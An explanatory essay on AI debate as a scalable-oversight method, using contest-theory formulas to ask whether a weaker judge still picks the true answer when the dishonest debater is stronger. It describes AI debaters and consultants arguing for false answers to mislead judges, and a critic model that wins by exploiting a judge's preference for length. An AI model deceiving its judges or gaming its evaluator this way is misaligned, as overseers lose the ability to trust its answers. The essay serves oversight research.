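# Whether Debate Between AI Systems Finds the Truth When the Dishonest Side Is Stronger

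## How AI debate works and what it assumes about the two sides

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than whoever checks their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI. They hoped that the true answer would be easier to defend, so the judge would usually choose it. They also assumed that the debaters would be about equally strong, so the method's usefulness depends heavily on whether it still works when the stronger debater defends the false answer.

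Such a method is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad, which they often can even for tasks they could not do themselves. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a person can recognise a robot's backflip without being able to steer the robot through it. But some answers have flaws too subtle for the person to find. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, written for someone who does not understand the science. Feedback from that reader rewards reports that look right, even if they are wrong.

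Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines it as the question of whether a limited overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system with substantially fewer resources. A second AI system could point out flaws in the first one's answer, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may any criticism of that criticism. In a debate, the two systems keep responding to each other until they reach something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if two copies of the program play on from that move to the end, the novice can count the score.

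In the 2018 version, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then picks the winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The verdicts serve as the reward in training, and a system trained this way could later answer questions without debating. In experiments, researchers usually assign the answers, one true and one false, so that they can check the verdict. The debater assigned the true answer is then the honest side and the other is the dishonest side, whatever either believes.

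### One question, argued two ways

In one debate from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, argued before a human judge about a science-fiction spy story. Only the debaters had the story's text. The question was why Pashkov, a Soviet agent, sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater A had to argue for the correct answer, that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Debater B had to argue that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Each speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified as verbatim.

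The judge started at 60% for A, on a hunch. The debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's. In its speech, A said that Pashkov frames the Cubans for theft by leaving an invoice in a stolen car, but quoted nothing to support this. Both debaters quoted Pashkov's remark "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" and read it in opposite ways. The judge moved to 50–50 and asked each to explain why its reading was better. The judge was still at 50–50 after the second and third rounds. A didn't quote the passage about the car and the invoice until its fourth speech.

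The judge sees only the question and the transcript, which consists of the speeches and the judge's own questions. The judge decides when to end the debate, and the judge's final probabilities are the verdict. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. This rewards judges for reporting their true beliefs and for using fewer rounds. A judge who stops at 50–50 gets −1 before the deduction. Other experiments fix the length. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) allowed three rounds of at most 150 words per debater and then asked the judge for a single choice.

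Consultancy is debate with only one debater. This system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before accepting or rejecting that answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. The consultant gets the true or the false answer at random, and the length limits are doubled so that the judge can receive as much text per round as in a debate.

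The Pashkov question was also used in a consultancy, with a human consultant defending the false answer. Over eleven speeches, the consultant kept returning to the line about disturbances. The judge asked what evidence a defender of the scapegoat answer would use. The consultant cited the Cubans' arrest and called the case a "tough sell". Neither of them mentioned the stolen car. The judge ended at 60% for the false answer but suspected that the consultant might be hiding something.

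Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model tries to mislead half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in roughly the same position as a consultancy judge. In the 2023 experiment, which used skilled human debaters, judges reached the true answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

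### The premise, and the condition attached to it

The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw and can choose where to look. If the claim holds, they hope training will settle at an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. They hope that both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They supported the idea with a proof about an idealised game with perfect play, but left it to experiments to test whether the claim is true of real judges and real questions.

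An example in "AI Safety via Debate" shows why the debaters' strength matters. Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply can change the judge's mind, so the outcome depends on whether the debaters find the replies. If Bali is the better choice but Bob has never heard of the expedited service, Alice wins with the worse answer, and a careful judge who also does not know about the service cannot prevent it.

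Irving and colleagues wrote that debate relies on agents that are "approximately matched in strength", because a debater that is too strong may tell lies its opponent cannot refute. They thought it would be easy to meet this condition by having one trained network play both sides. Later work kept the condition. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the proposal as a debate between "two equally capable AIs", and Michael and colleagues use nearly the same phrase.

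Michael and colleagues also consider adversarial trials, a human precedent for AI debate. Critics of these trials complain that the more skilful lawyer often wins, and that American prosecutors have more money than the defence, help from the police and forensic laboratories, and access to the crime scene. Michael and colleagues suggest that using the same model on both sides may remove differences in skill and information. It does remove many of them, but some remain, and future debates might not always be between copies of the same model.

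### Four ways to be stronger

The capability gap, meaning the difference in strength between the two debaters, can have several sources. The most familiar is persuasive skill, or how often a debater wins the judge's vote compared with another debater given the same facts and the same side. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues measured this skill by having two debaters argue each question twice, swapping sides, and averaging the results. They could also raise it without retraining the model, by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. They expressed the skill as an Elo rating, a score used in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings determines the predicted probability that one beats the other.

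A debater can also have more computation than its opponent, or pay less for it. Even if it is no more eloquent, it may follow longer chains of reasoning or try out more lines of attack before speaking. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) identifies a difficulty of this kind in the original theory, which assumed that the honest side could run a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. No real system can do that on a large problem, and an honest side without enough computation to defend a true answer gets little help from the answer being true.

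Better information is a separate advantage. Both debaters in the Pashkov debate had the whole story. A debater without it could not have known about the stolen car, however well or long it reasoned.

Finally, one role may be easier to play than the other. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single Google model to play both an author, who solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, who argues that the solution is wrong. In early runs with no word limit, the critic's speeches grew longer and it won on almost all problems, because the judge, a weaker model, favoured length. The critic is the dishonest side whenever the solution is correct. In the main experiments, the model solved a little under two thirds of the problems at the start and more as training went on, so a critic that won almost every time must often have beaten correct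 solutions. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error.

Speaking order can also give one side an advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that when debaters speak in turn, the judge significantly favours the second speaker, who has the last word. Kenton and colleagues (2024) detected no significant difference in judge accuracy between speaking in turn and speaking at once. The two findings may be compatible, because the last word could help the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others, so that its effects on average accuracy largely cancel out.

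### Why copies of one model can still be unequal

The author and the critic in the mathematics experiment shared all their weights, the learned numbers that determine what a network does. Their roles can still be unequal, and training can still teach some skills faster than others. When Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers in training the critic, the model learned to write critiques that convinced the judge, but slowly, perhaps because the judge's decisions were too inconsistent and too hard to change. Irving and colleagues had worried about a related cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

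Current models may be worse at lying than at the other skills debate requires, which would make experimental results look too good. When GPT-4 acted as consultant in Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges were correct 87% of the time if it argued for the false answer and 74% if it argued for the true one. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Companies train their models to be helpful and honest, which may make them bad at defending falsehoods. Michael and colleagues warn against relying on this weakness in training, because strong dishonest strategies could appear later, in more capable systems, before honest debaters have learned to counter them.

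The question can also favour one side. The truth advantage is the extra chance of winning that a debater gets from defending the true answer, with skill held fixed. It can be positive on average but negative on a particular question. In an experiment in the 2018 proposal, two players saw a handwritten digit, and a judge program saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. Both players used the same search method, so neither was more skilled. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, but the successful lies clustered on a few digits. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this, because players could reveal only bright pixels, and the natural way to refute an 8 is to show a dark spot where the 8 would have a stroke.

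A model can also sincerely believe the false answer it defends, in which case there is no lie to detect. Carro and colleagues recorded which side four models consistently took on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when defending the side they already took, although their arguments for the opposite side were rated as better written in a separate comparison. These questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment did not directly test whether debate favors the truth. Its results do suggest that a debater that is confident in a false answer may argue for it better than one that knows the answer is false.

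The truth advantage may also not be constant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for language models than for human persuaders and suggests that it may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. When people had little confidence in their initial view, the models were equally good at persuading them of true and false claims. Unlike debate, the study had no opposing debater to point out errors.

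### The judge gap is something else

The judge gap is the difference in ability between the debaters and the judge. Most experiments vary this gap while keeping the debaters equally capable. In their main comparisons, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for both debaters and changed only the judge, from a small open model up to Gemini Pro 1.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue against itself, with humans and a range of other models as judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats the two debaters as one party and the judge as the other.

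Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. They matched different models against each other to rate their skill, but they measured judge accuracy in debates between copies of the same model. Because both sides improved together, the result doesn't show what happens when only the dishonest side improves.

### What would count as truth prevailing

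One standard for debate is that the honest side wins more than half of the time. When one debater always argues for the true answer and the other for the false one, the honest side's win rate equals judge accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the judge picks the true answer. Blind guessing scores 50%. This standard matters most for training, where debaters earn reward by winning. If the honest side usually wins, honesty earns more reward than lying.

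A judge can meet that standard and still fail a second one, which is that the judge does better with the debate than without it. Carro and colleagues asked their judges for an answer before the debate and again afterwards. In one set-up, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The honest side won nearly four debates in five, but the judge would have done better alone. Human judges in the same study met both standards, with accuracy rising from 41% to 58%. They started so low partly because the design gave about half of them a false general belief about the topic.

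Debate should be compared with the judge answering directly. Beating consultancy is a lower bar, as Kenton and colleagues concede, because the consultant argues for the false answer half the time.

Averages over all debates can also hide how often the truth loses when the dishonest side is stronger. Suppose a strong debater beats a weak one 95% of the time when it has the true answer and 80% of the time when it has the false one. Averaged over both assignments, the judge's accuracy is 57.5%, which is better than guessing. But when the weaker debater is honest, the truth wins only 20% of the time, and both standards have to apply to those debates.

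## How truth and strength combine to decide who wins

Suppose again that a strong debater beats a weak one 95% of the time with the true answer and 80% of the time with the false one. Both figures reflect the debater's strength as well as the advantage or disadvantage of the side it argues. We need a formula for how these combine to separate their effects and to work out what a wider gap in strength would do. Economists have developed such formulas for lobbying, lawsuits and advertising, where rivals also put effort into winning over an audience and the side with the better case may have fewer resources.

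Economists call such a formula a contest success function. It turns the two sides' efforts and abilities into each side's probability of winning. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock's work of 1980 on rent-seeking, in which companies or lobbyists spend money competing for a government favour. If the honest side puts in effort H and the dishonest side puts in effort D, then:

honest side's chance = H^r / (H^r + D^r)

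Effort can mean money, words or computation. The exponent r sets how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its rival wins about 59% of contests when r is ½, about 67% when r is 1, and 80% when r is 2. Only the ratio of the efforts matters, so if both sides double their effort, their chances stay the same.

### Adding a weight for being right

Tullock's formula gives a liar and a truth-teller with equal budgets equal chances. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, changed that for lawsuits. In their litigation success function, a plaintiff's success depends on the defendant's true degree of fault as well as on each side's effort. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, write the function out. Fault is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the plaintiff's effort, and one minus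 that number multiplies the defendant's. For a debate, let t be the weight on the honest side:

honest side's chance = t·H^r / (t·H^r + (1 − t)·D^r)

When both sides make the same effort, the honest side wins with probability t. If t is 0.64 and the dishonest side then doubles its effort, the honest side's chance of winning falls from 64% to 56% when r is ½, 47% when r is 1 and 31% when r is 2.

Hirshleifer and Osborne count a lawsuit as just when the plaintiff's relative success equals the defendant's degree of fault, and they find that this depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. Under the formula above, success equals fault when both sides make equal efforts. When efforts are unequal, the gap between success and fault grows as r rises. Debate needs a stricter standard because a defendant can be 64% at fault, whereas an answer is either true or false. With t at 0.64, the judge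 still picks the false answer in 36% of evenly matched debates.

Another version puts merit on an open-ended scale. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019), in *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation*, build on a formula by Farmer and Pecorino that multiplies the defendant's effort by e^(−M). Here M is the merit of the plaintiff's case, which is positive if the facts favour the plaintiff and negative if they favour the defendant. Dividing the chance of winning by the chance of losing gives the odds, and taking logarithms gives:

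log odds = M + r·log(plaintiff's effort / defendant's effort)

This form adds merit to relative effort, so being right gives a fixed advantage that the other side can always cancel with enough extra effort.

### A judge who weighs evidence

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive one of these formulas from the reasoning of a court that tries to reach the right verdict, so the formulas can describe more than bribery or brute force. The same steps work for a debate.

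The judge starts with a prior, π, which is the probability it gives to the honest side's answer before hearing anything. Each side then spends resources to produce evidence, whose strength lies between 0 and 1. The honest side gets stronger evidence for the same spending because it has the truth. If the honest side spends H and the dishonest side spends D, the strengths of their evidence are t·f(H) and (1 − t)·f(D), where f rises with spending and t is above ½.

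Next, the judge forms a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable this evidence would be if the honest side's answer were true than if it were false. Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that this equals the ratio of the two evidence strengths, or some power of it. They take the idea from experiments on perception, in which people's sense of brightness or loudness follows a power law. They also show that the same expression follows if the judge holds certain beliefs about how evidence is distributed. By Bayes' rule, the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio give the judge's new odds. In the simplest case, the judge's new belief in the honest side's answer is:

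π·t·f(H) / (π·t·f(H) + (1 − π)·(1 − t)·f(D))

With a neutral prior of ½ and f(H) = H^r, this is the litigation success function again.

If the judge picks each answer with a probability equal to its belief in that answer, the expression above is also the honest side's chance of winning. If the judge instead always picks the more probable answer, and the debaters know its prior, the side that brings the judge past 50% wins with certainty, however narrow its lead. If the debaters don't know the prior and consider every value equally likely, their chances follow the same smooth formula without π. The smooth curve can therefore come from the debaters' uncertainty about the judge, even if the judge never decides at random.

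The derivation assumes a rather naive judge, who sees the evidence but not the spending behind it, does not know how spending produces evidence, and does not try to guess. Skaperdas and Vaidya defend this as a fair approximation for juries and many other audiences, citing psychological research on how people respond to messages. They also accept that such a judge can be misled, since the side that spends more may be wrong. The judge in an AI debate may know more. If it knows that one debater had ten times as much computation as the other, it could discount that debater's evidence.

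The derivation also assumes that truth makes evidence easier to produce, but this is not always the case. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention asbestos cases, in which plaintiffs struggle to prove that asbestos caused their illness. For a plaintiff who is right, t would then be below ½, as it was for an honest player defending a 5 in the digit experiment.

Spending is only one source of strength. In *Contested Persuasion*, Skaperdas and Vaidya add a fixed input that includes expertise, databases and access to the decision-maker. The formula then makes a debater's evidence depend on its existing capability as well as on what it spends in one debate. They also suggest that in politics, t depends on how well informed voters are and how well the media filter out false statements. Software that verifies quotations, as in the Pashkov debate, should similarly raise t, because a debater can no longer gain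 by inventing a quotation.

### Elo ratings as strengths

The Elo ratings used in debate experiments are a contest success function too. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)). Multiplying the top and bottom by 10^(E1/400) gives:

10^(E1/400) / (10^(E1/400) + 10^(E2/400))

This is Tullock's formula with r equal to 1 and 10^(E/400) in place of effort. An extra 400 points multiplies a debater's strength by ten, and an extra 100 multiplies it by about 1.78. A debater wins 64% of the time against an opponent rated 100 points lower and 76% against one rated 200 points lower.

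Truth, effort and the judge's prior all multiply the odds, so they can all be measured in Elo points. A truth weight of 0.64 equals 100 points, because 0.64 divided by 0.36 is 1.78, which is the odds a 100-point lead gives. A judge who starts at 60% for one side, as the Pashkov judge did, gives that side about 70 points. Doubling a debater's effort adds about 120 points multiplied by r. If a debater gained 60 points from having twice as many draft arguments to choose from, r would be ½.

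That last calculation assumes that each doubling adds the same number of points. Osório and Luppi describe an alternative, which Hirshleifer proposed in 1989, that replaces H^r with e^(kH), where k is a constant. Each extra unit of effort then adds the same number of points, so a debater allowed 1,000 words against an opponent's 500 has the same edge as one allowed 1,500 against 1,000. Under Tullock's version, the edge is larger in the first case.

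Elo ratings also measure strength only for the debaters and judge that produced them. Khan and colleagues got different ratings for the same debates when they changed the judge. A single rating per debater can't show that a trick works against one opponent but fails against others.

### The break-even rule

Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the truth advantage in Elo points, T. Let the capability gap, G, be the number of points by which the dishonest side would lead if both debaters were defending the same kind of answer. If T is the same for both debaters, the honest side enters the debate with a lead of T − G points, and:

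honest side's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((G − T)/400))

The honest side wins more than half the time only if its truth advantage, T, exceeds the capability gap against it, G. In terms of effort, t/(1 − t) must exceed (D/H)^r. With t at 0.64, the dishonest side breaks even with 1.78 times the honest side's effort when r is 1, 3.16 times when r is ½, and 1.33 times when r is 2.

The table below applies the formula to a truth advantage of 100 points. The advantage is an assumption chosen for illustration, not a measurement.

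| Capability gap (Elo points) | Honest side wins when stronger | Honest side wins when weaker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 100 | 76% | 50% | 63% |
| 200 | 85% | 36% | 60% |
| 400 | 95% | 15% | 55% |
| 800 | 99% | 2% | 51% |

The true answer's average win rate stays above 50% however wide the gap between the debaters, as long as the truth advantage is positive. As the gap grows from 0 to 400 points, this average falls only from 64% to 55%, but the weaker debater's chance of winning with the true answer falls from 64% to 15%. At 800 points, the stronger debater wins almost every debate, so the verdict depends on which answer it was given.

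The calculation also works in reverse, from win rates to the capability gap (G) and the truth advantage (T), if the same two debaters have argued both sides of the questions. The strong debater's lead is G + T when it has the true answer and G − T when it has the false one. In the example, it wins 95% of the time with the true answer and 80% with the false one, which correspond to leads of about 512 and 241 points. The capability gap is therefore about 376 points and the truth advantage about 135.

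The truth advantage also varies from question to question. Suppose it is 300 points on half the questions and −100 on the other half. The mean is still 100, but the honest side now wins 60% of debates between evenly matched debaters, instead of the 64% it would win if the advantage were 100 on every question. Against an opponent 200 points stronger, the honest side wins 64% of the time on the favourable questions and 15% on the others.

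### Does the truth advantage grow with skill?

The worked example holds the truth advantage fixed, but in Khan and colleagues' tournament it was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Most of the benefit of this larger advantage comes when both sides improve. If only the dishonest side becomes more skilful, the honest side gets no better at defending the truth, and the effect on its chances depends on how much the added skill raises its opponent's rating for defending incorrect answers.

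Suppose each point of skill adds 1.2 points to a debater's correct-answer rating and 0.8 to its incorrect-answer rating, and the truth advantage starts at 100. If both debaters gain 200 points of skill, the advantage grows to 180 and the honest side's chance of winning rises from 64% to 74%. If only the dishonest side gains them, the honest side's chance falls to 41%, which is a little better than the 36% in the table but still a losing position. Extra skill on the dishonest side would lower the honest side's chance unless it added nothing to the incorrect-answer rating.

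That could happen if skill at lying stops improving beyond some level of general ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models skill at a game as flat below some minimum of general ability, then rising in a straight line, then flat again. The researchers tested this on a game in which players take turns adding to a count and try to reach 21 first. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the models' ratings levelled off once they had found the winning strategy.

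The debate ratings for lying and for defending the truth could level off at different points. If even the best available lie can be only moderately convincing, the rating for lying may level off first, and the truth advantage then grows. If the honest case rests on one passage that any competent debater would quote, the rating for defending the truth may level off first. Further skill then helps only the liar, and the truth advantage shrinks. The debate results in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* can't show which is more common. On one set of questions, the debaters' joint rating stayed flat as they became more able, but this may be because better liars faced better opponents.

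The effect of a debater's side also differs from model to model. Carro and colleagues rated debaters separately for arguing with and against their prior beliefs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 had nearly the same rating when each argued for what it believed. Arguing against their beliefs lowered Claude's rating much more than o3's, which left o3 the stronger debater overall. These ratings measure the effect of belief, not truth, but they show why one number may not describe the gap between two models.

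### Can enough strength always beat the truth?

In a ratio formula, the honest side's chance falls towards zero as its opponent's effort grows without limit. Osório and Luppi object that in litigation even unlimited effort may not guarantee a win. In their own function, each side's argument has a fixed strength between ½ and 1, which is the share of it that is sound. The opponent can exploit the rest. If the honest side's argument has strength a and the dishonest side's has strength b, then:

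honest side's chance = (a·H + (1 − b)·D) / (H + D)

The more the dishonest side argues, the more unsound material it gives its opponent, so the honest side's chance of winning never drops below 1 − b. The next table compares this function with the litigation success function. In all four columns, the honest side wins 64% of the time at equal effort. The last column uses a = 0.9 and b = 0.62.

| Dishonest side's effort, relative to honest side's | Ratio form, r = ½ | Ratio form, r = 1 | Ratio form, r = 2 | Osório and Luppi |
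|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 times | 56% | 47% | 31% | 55% |
| 4 times | 47% | 31% | 10% | 48% |
| 16 times | 31% | 10% | 1% | 41% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38% |

In the last column, the honest side falls below 50% once its opponent makes more than 3.3 times its effort, but it never falls below 38%. This floor depends on b staying fixed, and it disappears as b approaches 1. Osório and Luppi note that argument strength could rise with effort, and a more capable AI debater may well choose lies with fewer weak points.

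Skaperdas and Vaidya derive a difference form that also has a floor. Here each side searches for a single piece of favourable evidence and either finds it or doesn't, and more spending improves the chance of finding it. Suppose the judge picks the more probable answer, the debaters don't know the judge's prior, and evidence for either side carries equal force. The honest side's chance is then:

½ + (k/2)·(honest side's chance of finding evidence − dishonest side's chance of finding evidence)

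The number k lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far one piece of evidence moves the judge. Suppose k is close to 1 and a thorough search finds evidence for the true answer 64% of the time and for the false answer 36% of the time. If both sides search thoroughly, the honest side wins 64% of debates. If the honest side is only half as likely to find evidence as it would be with a thorough search, it wins 48%. If it finds nothing, it still wins 32%, because the dishonest side often finds nothing either.

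The ratio and difference forms also give different results when both sides get stronger together. In Tullock's ratio formula, equal increases in effort cancel out. In the difference form, they raise the honest side's chance of winning from 50%, when neither side searches, towards 64%. Khan and colleagues found that judges did better when both debaters were more persuasive, which fits the difference form but also fits a ratio form in which the truth advantage grows with skill.

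Real debates probably contain elements of both forms. In the Pashkov debate, a debater either quoted the passage about the stolen car or did not, as in the difference form. The argument over the remark about disturbances was closer to the ratio form, because the judge had to weigh two readings of the same words. To find out whether the honest side's chance of winning levels off or keeps falling, researchers would have to strengthen the dishonest debater while leaving the honest one unchanged. They would also have to track each side's effort, because these formulas take effort as given, and a debater that expects to lose may not try as hard.

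## Why a large gap makes the weaker side try less

In a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign, each side decides how much to spend, and has little reason to spend more if the extra money would barely change its chance of winning. The discouragement effect is the fall in effort when one contestant is much stronger than the other. In a debate, it could make the truth less likely to win, because a weaker honest side would get less out of each unit of effort and might also put in less.

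### What each side spends

Suppose winning is worth V to either side. Call the honest side 1 and the dishonest side 2. They choose their efforts, x1 and x2, at the same time, and each unit of effort costs them c1 and c2. A debater that needs five times as much computation to produce an equally good argument has five times the unit cost. The honest side's chance of winning is:

p1 = a·x1^r / (a·x1^r + x2^r)

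This is the litigation success function again, with *a* in place of *t*/(1 − *t*). At equal effort, *a* is the honest side's odds of winning. The dishonest side's chance, *p2*, is 1 − *p1*.

The honest side expects to win p1·V and pays c1·x1. It should add effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. Differentiating the formula shows that a small extra unit raises p1 by r·p1·p2/x1, so the honest side stops where:

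r·V·p1·p2 = c1·x1

The same steps for the dishonest side give r·V·p1·p2 = c2·x2. The left-hand sides are identical, so both sides spend the same amount, r·V·p1·p2. The side with the lower unit cost gets more effort for that money, and x1/x2 equals c2/c1. Putting this ratio back into the first formula gives:

p1 = a·c2^r / (a·c2^r + c1^r)

Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) derive the same result in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* for contests where neither player has the truth on its side, so a is 1.

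With a = 2 and r = 1, truth doubles the honest side's odds, which is worth about 120 Elo points. With equal costs, the honest side wins 67% of the time and each side spends 0.22V. If the honest side's costs are five times its opponent's, it wins 29% of the time and each side spends 0.20V. If they are twenty times its opponent's, it wins 9% of the time and each side spends 0.08V.

As the gap widens in the dishonest side's favor, both sides spend more at first, then less. Spending peaks at 0.25V when the honest side's costs are exactly twice its opponent's, because the opponent's greater strength then cancels the advantage of arguing for the truth and the debate is even. Spending drops below its level at equal costs only when the honest side's costs are more than four times its opponent's.

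In this model, discouragement does not change the honest side's chance of winning, because both sides cut their spending equally. The chance is the same as it would be if both had equal fixed budgets. But the judge sees much less argument than when the sides are evenly matched. At a twentyfold cost disadvantage, the honest side would produce 5% as much argument if it kept its spending up. Because it also spends less, it produces about 2%, while the dishonest side still produces 37%.

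Winning may also be worth more to one side than to the other, as in the contest that Goel and Goyal (2023) solve in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*. If both sides have the same unit costs, each spends the same fraction of what winning is worth to it. A dishonest side with five times as much to gain therefore has the same advantage as one with a fifth of the honest side's unit costs.

### When the weaker side stops competing

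This equilibrium exists only if neither side would do better by spending nothing. The honest side's expected profit is p1·V·(1 − r·p2), which is positive when r is at most 1, so the equilibrium exists however wide the gap is. When r is between 1 and 2, each side needs a chance of winning of at least (r − 1)/r to cover its costs, a threshold that *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) also derives. If r is 1.5 and a is still 2, the threshold is one third, and the honest side falls below it once its costs exceed about 2.5 times its opponent's. When r is above 2, both sides would need more than a 50% chance, which is impossible.

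A side that falls below the threshold can't stay out of every debate. If it did, its opponent would cut its own effort to almost nothing, and competing would be worthwhile again. The weaker side therefore decides at random whether to compete in each debate. When r is 1.5 and the same effort is five times as burdensome for the honest side, it competes in about half of debates and wins a third of those, or about 17% overall.

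Splitting a debate into several points can also make the weaker side withdraw. Fan and colleagues study contests in which two players compete in several battles at once. If the player who wins most battles takes the whole prize, an equilibrium in which each player settles on one level of effort is guaranteed at every cost gap only when r is at most ½ for three battles or ⅓ for five. In a debate with r at 1 and a fivefold cost disadvantage, the honest side wins a single point 29% of the time but a majority of three points only 20% of the time. Competing on all three would cost it 0.25V for an expected prize of 0.20V, so it does better to withdraw.

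The extreme case is the all-pay auction, which Baye, Kovenock and de Vries analysed in 1996. The side that makes more effort always wins, and neither side recovers its effort. Tullock's formula approaches this as r grows without limit, but the weight a then matters only in a tie. To keep truth in the comparison, we can instead count each unit of honest effort double. A fivefold cost disadvantage then becomes an effective disadvantage of 2.5.

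The honest side will never spend more than V. The dishonest side can beat that maximum by spending just over V/2.5, or 0.4V, which guarantees it a profit of nearly 0.6V. It will sometimes choose a very low effort only if that is equally profitable, so a very low effort must win about 60% of the time. That is possible only if the honest side makes no effort in 60% of debates. In the other 40%, once the dishonest side's advantage is counted, both sides' efforts are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, so the honest side wins half of those debates, or 20% overall.

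| Honest side's cost, relative to opponent's | Ratio formula: honest side wins | Ratio formula: each side spends | All-pay: honest side wins | All-pay: honest side stays out | All-pay: each side spends on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 0.22V | 75% | 0% | 0.25V |
| 2 times | 50% | 0.25V | 50% | 0% | 0.50V |
| 5 times | 29% | 0.20V | 20% | 60% | 0.20V |
| 20 times | 9% | 0.08V | 5% | 90% | 0.05V |

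When a judge always rewards the better-argued side, however small the difference, the debate is close to an all-pay auction. Such a judge gets the most effort out of evenly matched debaters, but an honest side facing a much stronger opponent usually has no reason to take part.

### If one side commits first

In these models the two sides choose their efforts at the same time. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, studied what happens when one side can commit to an effort before the other responds. He found that if the favourite commits first, it chooses more effort than it would in a simultaneous contest, and if the underdog does, it chooses less.

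If the honest side is the underdog, it wins less often when either side commits first than when both commit at once. Take the ratio formula with a = 2, r = 1 and a fivefold cost disadvantage, where the honest side wins 29% of simultaneous debates. If the dishonest side commits first, it does best to spend 0.4V, about twice what it spends in a simultaneous debate. Any reply would then cost the honest side more than it could expect to gain, so it gives up and always loses. If the honest side commits first, it does best to spend 0.1V, about half what it spends in a simultaneous debate, and the dishonest side responds by spending less too. The honest side saves money but wins only 20% of the time.

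Both sides would prefer the honest side to commit first and the dishonest side to respond, although this order makes the true answer less likely to win than in a simultaneous debate. The honest side's expected profit is 0.10V when it commits first, 0.08V when the choices are simultaneous and nothing when it responds. The dishonest side's expected profit is 0.64V when it responds, 0.60V when it commits first and 0.51V when the choices are simultaneous.

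This depends on the two sides being unequal. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved that neither of two identical players gains by committing when each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. People behave partly as the theory predicts. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, ran a laboratory contest and found that favourites who moved first put in more effort than the simultaneous equilibrium predicts, and that underdogs often chose the best reply. The players' combined effort was also significantly higher than in that equilibrium.

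A debater could commit to a high level of effort by buying computation in advance, where its opponent can see it, or by opening with a very long case. In the Pashkov debate, the two sides wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, so neither could use its opening to discourage the other from trying.

### Evidence from sport and the laboratory

The best-known field evidence for discouragement comes from golf. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments that Tiger Woods entered with their scores in those he missed. On average, they took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round when Woods was playing and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing. Brown found no evidence that media attention or riskier play caused it.

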